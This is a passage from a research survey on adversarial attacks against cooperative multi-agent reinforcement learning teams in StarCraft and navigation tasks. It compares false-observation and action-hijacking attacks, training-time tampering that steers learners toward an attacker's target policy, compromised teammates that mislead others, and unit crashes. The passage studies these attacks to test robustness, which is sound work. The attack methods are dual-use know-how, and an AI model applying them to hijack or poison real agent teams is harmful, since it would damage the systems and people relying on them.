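In StarCraft, every attacker in the table that pushed the win rate below 5% by interfering with one agent at a time had first practised with the team. This practice seems to matter more than access to the agents' weights. In the MARLSafe tests on 2s3z, a controlled agent that had practised without access to any weights did far more damage to a MAPPO team than a small gradient step computed from the weights.

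The attacks confined to a few time steps all replace actions. None of the observation attacks in the table was that brief.

### False observations and controlled actions

A false observation doesn't move a unit or fire a shot. It reaches the game only through the action that the deceived agent then chooses. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) gives the formula for a single agent, and for a team it becomes

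$$s_{t+1} \sim P\big(\cdot \mid s_t,\ \pi_v(\tilde{o}^v_t),\ \mathbf{a}^{-v}_t\big),$$

where $\tilde{o}^v_t$ is what the compromised agent sees. Whichever $\tilde{o}^v_t$ the attacker picks, the agent responds with an action that an attacker in control of it could have ordered directly, so the best observation attack should do no more harm than the best action attack.

Li and colleagues, who study Byzantine agents (team members that may do anything at all), write that observation attacks "ultimately affect agents' choices of actions". Their experiments fit this argument. RMAAC, a defence designed for false observations, withstood those but failed when an attacker controlled an agent's actions. Their own defence, trained only against a controlled agent, also withstood false observations.

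The clearest measurement comes from Lin and colleagues, whose false observations did almost as much damage as direct control of the same Stalker.

One pair of results seems to contradict the argument. The team lost 9.48 points when the attacker directly ordered the Stalker's lowest-valued action, but 9.78 when the attacker used false observations to push the Stalker toward that action. The difference may be due to chance. Even if it is real, the upper limit comes from the most harmful way of controlling the agent, which isn't always taking the lowest-valued action. A deceived Stalker that sometimes takes a different action can do more harm by accident.

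The argument assumes the same agent, time steps and knowledge, and also that the attacker can order any action. In SAJA, Guo and colleagues limit the size of each change to an observation or an action. An attacker with these limits can gain by changing both, because the false observation shifts the agent's action and the attacker can then shift it further.

Control of one agent sets no limit on what an attacker can do by deceiving others. By switching between agents, AdapAM did more damage to the 8m team than the re-run of AMI, which controlled one fixed agent. Testing each agent in turn doesn't solve this, as the example of the two healers showed. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures how far the joint effect of several agents differs from the sum of their separate effects:

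$$\Delta_{joint} - \sum_{i} \Delta_i.$$

Suppose that deceiving either of two agents alone raises the safety cost by 1, but deceiving both raises it by 5 (invented numbers). The joint attack then adds 3 more than the two separate attacks combined, so a tester has to control both agents at once to bound the harm from deceiving them. The same problem arises when two agents read the same falsified data, as agents at neighbouring junctions might.

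Memory creates another exception. Suppose an attacker can interfere with a QMIX agent only at step 5. If the attacker replaces the agent's action, the agent chooses for itself from step 6, using true observations. A falsified observation, however, also enters the network's memory and may still influence the agent's choice at step 10. A replaced action can affect the memory too, since the agent's last action is one of its inputs, but it gives the attacker much less influence. The exception matters only for brief attacks, because an attacker who controls the agent's actions at every step can directly order any action the corrupted memory would have produced.

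None of the experiments above measured this effect, and it could be small. Schott and colleagues report that networks with memory can be more resilient to a single false observation, because they base each decision on a sequence of observations. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019), one false input made an agent misbehave several steps later by sending it down a different path. A single replaced action could have done the same, so a delayed mistake isn't evidence of corrupted memory.

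### Two meanings of "black-box"

Most researchers call an attack black-box if the attacker has no access to the target's network. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) specifies that such an attacker has no access to the target's training settings, training rewards or value function, or to the structure, weights or internal activity of its network. These restrictions don't rule out access to a simulator, and attackers who meet this definition often practise against the target for many games.

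Andam and colleagues use the term more strictly. Their attacker can't see actions or rewards, can't query the agents and has no copy of the training environment. Of the attacks in the table, only Misalign, Hadamard and the constant lie about queues in Cologne meet this standard.

Several claims that an attack is practical depend on what "practical" means. Li and colleagues call AMI practical because the attacker needs no weights. Their examples are a malicious worker in a shared computing cluster and a driver surrounded by autonomous cars. Either attacker would control an agent and see what it sees, but would not necessarily have the simulator that AMI's training requires.

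Chen and colleagues criticise AMCA for relying on a value function that an outsider wouldn't have, but AdapAM needs the full state and the reward, which an outsider may not have either.

Peng and colleagues' assumptions partly meet the stricter meaning. Their attacker doesn't manipulate the environment, see the global state throughout or take part in the team's task, but they still trained their neutral units against the team.

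Andam and colleagues also tested how much the extra access helps. They gave a rival attacker observations and actions from 5,000 time steps, enough to train copies of the agents. Misalign, which uses no action data, did more damage than this rival at many perturbation sizes in five of the six StarCraft battles. In two of them it came close to an attack that used the agents' real weights. In six of the ten foraging tasks, either Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat the attack that used copies.

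But the rival attacks only made each agent's preferred action less likely, whereas AdapAM uses its copies to search for the action that would hurt the team most. The comparison suggests that seeing actions does little to help an attacker that doesn't plan with them, but it doesn't measure how much planning helps.

### Tampering while the team learns

An attacker with access to training may want the agents to learn a particular policy, not just a bad one. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who sits between the agents and their environment, sees every state, action and reward, and can change the actions and rewards. They call an attack efficient and successful if the amount of tampering and the number of departures from the attacker's target policy both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The attacker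 must therefore rarely interfere once the agents follow the target policy.

In some games, no attack on actions alone can achieve this, even if the attacker knows the game completely. The same is true of attacks on rewards alone if the false rewards must stay within the normal range. Both results are proved for attackers whose tampering depends only on the current step.

An invented game with one learner shows why. The learner chooses Stay or Go and gets a reward of 0.1 for either choice. Go always leads to a rich state, where the reward is 0.9. Stay leads there one time in ten and otherwise to a poor state, where the reward is 0.1. The attacker wants the learner to choose Stay, and no reward may fall below 0.

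| What the attacker falsifies (invented numbers) | Average total for Stay | Average total for Go |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Actions: Go becomes Stay | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Rewards: Go pays 0 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Changing only the action makes Go and Stay equally good, so the learner has no reason to prefer Stay. Changing only the reward for Go isn't enough either, because the learner can still make up the loss in the rich state. The attacker can't keep cutting the reward in the rich state, because even a learner that chooses Stay, as the attacker wants, reaches that state in a tenth of its games, so the tampering would never die away. Changing both the action and the reward for Go works because Go then leads nowhere better than Stay and earns a lower reward.

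Liu and Lai prove that this combination works in general if the target actions always pay something. The expected amount of tampering is at most

$$\frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{min}},$$

where $m$ is the number of agents and $R_{min}$ is the smallest average reward for a target action. $\mathcal{R}(T)$ limits each agent's regret over $T$ steps, which is the reward it misses compared with the best fixed policy. Agents that learn quickly have less regret, so this bound is lower for them.

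This attack requires knowing only the target policy, not the game. An attacker without a target policy can explore first to find one. Liu and Lai show that, against one learning algorithm, the tampering then grows no faster than $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ games, so a thousand times as many games involve at most about a hundred times as much tampering. They call this case black-box, although the attacker still sees every state, action and reward.

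These limits don't conflict with the MARLSafe result, because its attacker only wanted the team to fail and reversed a tenth of the rewards in every training game. The proofs also concern games with a finite number of states that every agent can see, so they don't apply directly to neural networks playing StarCraft.

### Which assumptions are realistic

Li and colleagues call observation attacks "highly impractical". In their example of a self-driving car, an attacker would need the network's weights and would have to alter individual pixels of the camera image at every time step. Andam and colleagues also consider it impractical for an attacker to know everything about the deployed policies.

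Chen and colleagues object to assuming that an attacker can control an agent's actions during the attack. They call permission to do so "a rare case in practice", whereas someone could stick a patch on the agent's camera. Yet their own attacker controls actions during preparation, which they justify with the example of a driver who overrides an autonomous car. Such a driver could presumably override the car during the attack as well.

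Each objection applies to a different kind of attacker. A hijacker or a dishonest participant controls an agent's actions, while someone who tampers with a sensor can alter only its observations. The two kinds of access may also occur together more often than the dispute suggests. A robot that acts on its own has to store its policy network onboard, so someone who captures it can probably read the weights.

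Lin and colleagues assumed the attacker controlled a single agent because an intruder in a distributed system might get into one node but not all of them. Andam and colleagues compare Misalign to intercepting messages between machines, and Hadamard to feeding false signals to a GPS receiver. They don't address how an attacker would gain access to a whole team. They doubt that a weak attacker could always stop a team completely, and suggest measuring how much longer the team's task takes, since delay uses energy and computing time.

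The Stalker's false observations could contain impossible values, but this mattered less than it might seem. Lin and colleagues noticed no major difference when they repeated the attack while changing only the continuous inputs, such as distances and health.

Researchers on both sides also defend their attacks as tests to run before deployment. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents white-box attacks as a security audit that can expose weaknesses a less powerful test would miss, and Li and colleagues recommend AMI for the same purpose. This is a good argument for running the tests, because the team's owner has the weights, the simulator and the teammates. But the owner can't tell from a 0% win rate obtained this way how likely an outsider is to achieve the same result.

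Passing such a test is weaker evidence of safety than failing is of vulnerability, because training may not find the most harmful policy. Li and colleagues prove only that such a policy exists against any team whose policies are fixed. Hu and Zhang's attacker did less damage with two Marines than with one, so an owner who ran only the two-Marine test would have underestimated the danger.

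## Misled teammates or a missing member

An owner who sees a 0% win rate in such a test also needs to know why the team lost. A spare unit would help if the team was merely one unit short, but a compromised agent that misled the others might mislead the spare too.

### Five ways to change one agent

Running the same team through five versions of the same battle, with the teammates' policies frozen, would help to separate these causes.

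| What the compromised agent does | What the team suffers |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is absent | The loss of a working member |
| Stands idle | That loss, though the agent may also block the way or draw fire |
| Acts at random | That loss, plus any accidental confusion |
| Acts to lose, unseen by its teammates | That loss, plus direct harm |
| Acts to mislead its teammates | That loss, direct harm and the teammates' own mistakes |

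It is hardest to arrange a condition where the compromised agent acts to lose without also misleading its teammates, because trained teammates react to what they see. In StarCraft, a tester could blank out the compromised unit in its teammates' observations, as if it had died or moved out of sight.

Even removing the agent does more than reduce the team's strength, because the others may rely on it. Let $J_0$ be the full team's expected return, $J_1$ its return with one agent removed, and $J_m$ its return when that agent misleads the others. Let $J_1^*$ be the return of a team that trained at the smaller size. Then

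$$J_0 - J_m = (J_0 - J_1^*) + (J_1^* - J_1) + (J_1 - J_m).$$

$J_0 - J_1^*$ is the performance the team loses without the agent's contribution. $J_1^* - J_1$ is the additional loss caused by the other agents' reliance on it, and $J_1 - J_m$ is the harm the agent does by being present and hostile.

When one agent stops working, a team can fail solely because the others relied on it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, trained two QMIX agents to press two buttons on a ten-by-ten grid within 20 steps. Each agent observed only its own location. When one agent stood still, the other pressed the button nearest to it and then wandered. It couldn't see its partner, so the partner couldn't have misled it. An agent that had trained with occasional breakdowns pressed both buttons, so one agent was enough for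 the task.

### What one lost Stalker explains

In the five-against-five battle that Lin and colleagues used, a Stalker acting at random already cut the team's win rate to 3.4%. The further fall to 0% under a learned policy is therefore weak evidence of deception.

The rewards give a finer measure. The random Stalker reduced the team's reward by 8.90 points and the learned policy reduced it by 10.65, the largest loss, so random behaviour accounts for 84% of that loss. A Stalker forced to take its lowest-valued action was close to being absent, because it walked out of the enemy's sight and hid, even after the rest of its team had died. This reduced the reward by 9.48 points, or 89% of the largest loss, although some of the reduction could come from teammates reacting to its departure.

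The learned policy lowered the team's reward by only 1.17 points more than hiding did. That difference corresponds to about 60 points of damage, less than half of a Zealot's combined health and shields. Under this policy the Stalker also hid at first, then, once its team was nearly beaten, walked towards the enemy to die. Lin and colleagues saw it lure teammates only "at times".

An idle unit did similar damage on the 8m map. Lee, Kang and colleagues found that an ordinary QMIX team won 13.3% of its games there when one unit stood still.

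### Why the win rate exaggerates small losses

A battle is either won or lost, however close it was. Suppose a team's margin over the enemy averages $m$ and varies between games with standard deviation $\sigma$, following a normal distribution. Its win rate is then

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi(m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of two standard deviations, the team wins 97.7% of its games. If it loses just enough strength to become the enemy's equal, it wins 50%, and a further loss of the same size leaves it with 2.3%.

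The next table uses results from Lin and colleagues and from *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the MARLSafe tests. The last column, calculated from SMAC's default reward, shows the share of available damage and kill points that the team earned, excluding the bonus for winning.

| Map and team | Disturbance | Win rate | Reward | Share of damage and kill points |
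|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, MAPPO | False observations | 65.6% | 17.91 | 95% |
| 11m, MAPPO | False observations | 31.3% | 14.62 | 87% |
| 2s3z, QMIX | False observations | 9.4% | 11.85 | 71% |
| 2s3z, QMIX | Stalker acting at random | 3.4% | 11.10 | 68% |
| 11m, MAPPO | Learned control of one Marine | 0% | 10.53 | 70% |
| 2s3z, QMIX | Learned control of one Stalker | 0% | 9.35 | 58% |

The win rate can fall a lot when the team gets only slightly weaker. The team in the top row lost a third of its games while still earning 95% of the points. Near zero, the win rate barely changes as the team gets weaker. For example, the random and the controlled Stalker differ by 3.4 points in win rate but by ten points in the last column. An experiment that compares the five conditions therefore needs to report rewards, or use a battle that the team can still sometimes win.

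### Eleven against eleven

Jun Guo and colleagues gave the learned team on 11m an extra Marine to make the test of a hostile teammate fairer. Ten loyal Marines should be able to win even if the eleventh contributes nothing, so the researchers regard the team's collapse as strong proof that its policies are vulnerable.

The map controls for lost strength, since $J_1^*$ is close to the maximum, but it doesn't control for the ten Marines' reliance on the eleventh. Nobody ran the same team with the eleventh Marine idle or absent, so the collapse could have happened without any hostile behaviour.

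The number of enemies killed suggests how the loyal Marines fought. Under Lanchester's square law, ten Marines who fight only as well as eleven enemies should kill

$$11 - \sqrt{11^2 - 10^2} \approx 6.4$$

of them before dying. The MAPPO team killed 6.3 on average and the QMIX team 4.8. The MAPPO team fought roughly as ten Marines without any tactical advantage would, while the QMIX team did worse.

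Both teams also scattered their fire. A Marine has 45 health points, so a team that concentrated its fire perfectly would leave less than 45 points of damage on the surviving enemies. The rewards and kill counts imply about 77 points for MAPPO and 121 for QMIX. But the same calculation gives 72 and 89 for the games they lost under false observations, when there was no traitor on the team. So scattered fire alone is weak evidence that a hostile teammate caused it.

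### Random, losing and misleading agents compared

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to running the five conditions side by side. They took over one agent for a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the time steps. The agent acted at random, acted at moments when its choice seemed to matter most, or followed a policy trained to lower the team's reward. In a fourth version, the attacker's reward was

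$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_{KL}\big(p(\mathbf{a}^{-v}_t \mid a^v_t, s_t) \,\big\Vert\, p(\mathbf{a}^{-v}_t \mid \tilde{a}^v_t, s_t)\big),$$

where $a^v_t$ is the agent's normal action and $\tilde{a}^v_t$ its replacement. The sum grows as the teammates' predicted choices change, so this attacker learns to influence others whether or not the team suffers.

The table gives the results for an attacker with access to the team's policies. Navigation is the three-agent version of Spread, with MADDPG agents, and 3m is the StarCraft map, with QMIX agents.

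| Task and measure | Steps controlled | Random | Chosen moments | Trained to lower reward | Trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, landmarks covered (1.61 before) | 25% | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Navigation, landmarks covered | 100% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 3m, win rate (95.5% before) | 25% | 32% | 18% | 21% | 19% |
| 3m, win rate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In navigation, the misleading agent did twice as much damage as the random one when the attacker controlled it for a quarter of the steps. The difference almost disappeared when the attacker had control at every step.

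The random agent seems to have harmed its teammates as well. One agent can normally cover only one landmark, so if the other two had behaved as before, they should have covered at least 0.61 on average. Coverage fell below that in all four versions. The gap is small, though, and the agents can bump into each other, so obstruction may explain it.

Liu and colleagues describe a clearer case of confusion. The misleading agent left a landmark just as a teammate reached another, and the teammate then stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. On 3m, the agent sometimes led a teammate into an attack and then ran away.

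Misleading teammates isn't always the most harmful choice. In a third task, two agents try to hide from an opponent which of two landmarks is the target, and they earn reward as long as one of them stays near it. When the attacker had full control, random actions left the nearest agent 0.54 from the target on average, while the misleading policy left it 0.43 away.

### Harm beyond the missing member

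The robot experiment with Adversarial Minority Influence provides more direct evidence. Every attack that Li and colleagues compared deprived the team of one robot, but only theirs also drew a second one away.

Chen, Liao and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues, added hostile units to a complete team, which also rules out a missing member as the cause of the team's failure. But the added units may mislead the team or just get in its way, and these experiments don't separate the two effects. A suitable control would be an added unit that follows the same path as the hostile one but is invisible to the team.

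### Units that break down without an attacker

Zhao and colleagues also studied breakdowns in StarCraft. Each unit in a QMIX team had a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of crashing at the start of a battle, and a crashed unit acted at random until the battle ended. They used two standard maps, 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers face five Zealots, and 3s5z, where both sides have three Stalkers and five Zealots. They designed two more, 8m_vs_5z and 8s_vs_3s5z, to give the QMIX team enough spare strength that a crash would barely change the difficulty.

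They compared ordinary teams with teams that had trained with crashes. During that training, a "coach" program raised the crash rate when the team did well and lowered it when the team did badly.

These win rates mix battles with and without a crash. With $n$ units and a crash rate of $\alpha$, the average is

$$W(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^n\, w_0 + \big[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\big]\, w_1,$$

where $w_0$ is the win rate without a crash and $w_1$ the win rate with at least one. A team of eight with a 10% crash rate has no crash in 43% of its battles. The last column estimates $w_1$ from the results at 1% and 10%, rounded to the nearest 5%. It assumes that units crashed independently in the tests and that $w_1$ stays the same at both rates.

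| Map | Trained with crashes? | Wins, 1% crash rate | Wins, 5% | Wins, 10% | Estimated wins when a unit crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | No | 67.0% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 25% |
| 3s_vs_5z | Yes | 88.6% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 50% |
| 3s5z | No | 85.3% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 5% |
| 3s5z | Yes | 88.0% | 67.0% | 51.7% | 20% |
| 8m_vs_5z | No | 94.1% | 82.3% | 71.6% | 50% |
| 8m_vs_5z | Yes | 94.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 70% |
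| 8s_vs_3s5z | No | 88.6% | 75.8% | 68.6% | 50% |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | Yes | 93.9% | 84.5% | 71.3% | 50% |

In the even battle on 3s5z, an ordinary team with no attacker lost nearly every game in which a unit crashed, much as Lin and colleagues' team did with a random Stalker. These estimates are rough, since the standard deviations over five training runs reach 15 points.

Even on maps where the team had strength to spare, ordinary teams seem to have lost about half the battles in which a unit crashed. Zhao and colleagues show one reason. On the map with Marines and Zealots, a Marine acting at random caused a nearby teammate to stop making sensible choices too. A random agent is therefore not an exact stand-in for a missing one.

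On 8s_vs_3s5z, the ordinary team had learned simply to keep shooting, which works while all eight Stalkers do it. With one Stalker out of action, the team would have done better to split up, so that some Stalkers drew the Zealots away while the rest concentrated their fire.

Training with crashes helped most clearly on 8m_vs_5z. The gain on 3s_vs_5z is harder to interpret, because the team also improved by more than 21 points at the 1% rate, where 97% of battles have no crash. Much of what the team learned on that map must have been how to fight better in general.

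### Teams that fail undisturbed

Teams can also fail to coordinate when every member works. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, searched for starting positions that lead to such failures. Their agents learned by Q-learning from a shared reward, so in any given state they should all expect about the same return. The method measures how far they disagree:

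$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big| \max_{a} Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_{a} Q_j(o_j, a) \Big|.$$

If one agent expects a return of 100 and the other expects 20, $D$ is 80. The method tests only starting positions where $D$ exceeds a threshold, set so that about one position in ten qualifies.

In one task, a "speaker" tells a "listener" which landmark to go to. With separately trained agents and random starting positions, 5.0% of episodes counted as failures. Selecting starting positions by disagreement raised the failure rate to 11.4%, and adding a genetic search raised it to 22.7%. The selection made no useful difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies. Most failures in that game involved no unusual disagreement at any point.

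Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well. They acknowledge that they can't measure this. They count an episode as a failure when its reward falls below a threshold, but either cause can produce a low reward. The attack experiments that report only reward or wins have the same problem.

As a check, they counted visible events. In two-agent Spread with separately trained agents, the agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. In the speaker task, the listener ended up nearest the wrong landmark in 99.2% of failed episodes, but also in 64.4% of the others. Such counts are more informative than reward alone, but neither measure shows which agent was at fault, since a bad signal from the speaker is enough to send the listener to the wrong landmark.

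### An attacker the team never expected

Wu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Model and Method* that attacks on teams that have finished training may exaggerate their fragility, because the learner was not prepared for an attacker. In their 2022 experiments, they attacked during training instead, so the team could observe the disturbed games and adapt.

Wu and colleagues derived two attacks that alter some of the actions agents take while gathering experience. Each attack limits the number of changes so that they don't stand out from the random actions learning agents already take to explore. The altered games then enter the stored experience from which the team learns. Wu and colleagues report that both attacks significantly undermined the teams.

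This shows that a chance to adapt doesn't always protect a team. But the attack also disrupts the team's learning, so we can't tell from this how much surprise contributed to the earlier collapses. A better comparison would train one team with a hostile member and another without, then give both the same compromised agent after training.

The usual reply is that surprise is realistic. Liu and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that further learning can't introduce new faults. Li and colleagues also assume that deployed teams use frozen policies. Andam and colleagues add that an attacker can't always interfere with training.

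The measured collapse is therefore the relevant one for an owner whose frozen team has never trained with a failing member. It is less convincing as evidence about cooperative teams in general. The defended team on 4m_vs_3m stayed close to full reward with a hostile fourth Marine, and crash training appears to have helped on 8m_vs_5z, but both teams had more strength than they needed. On 3s5z, where the armies were even, the team still seems to have lost about four in five of the battles in which a unit crashed, even though it had trained for crashes.
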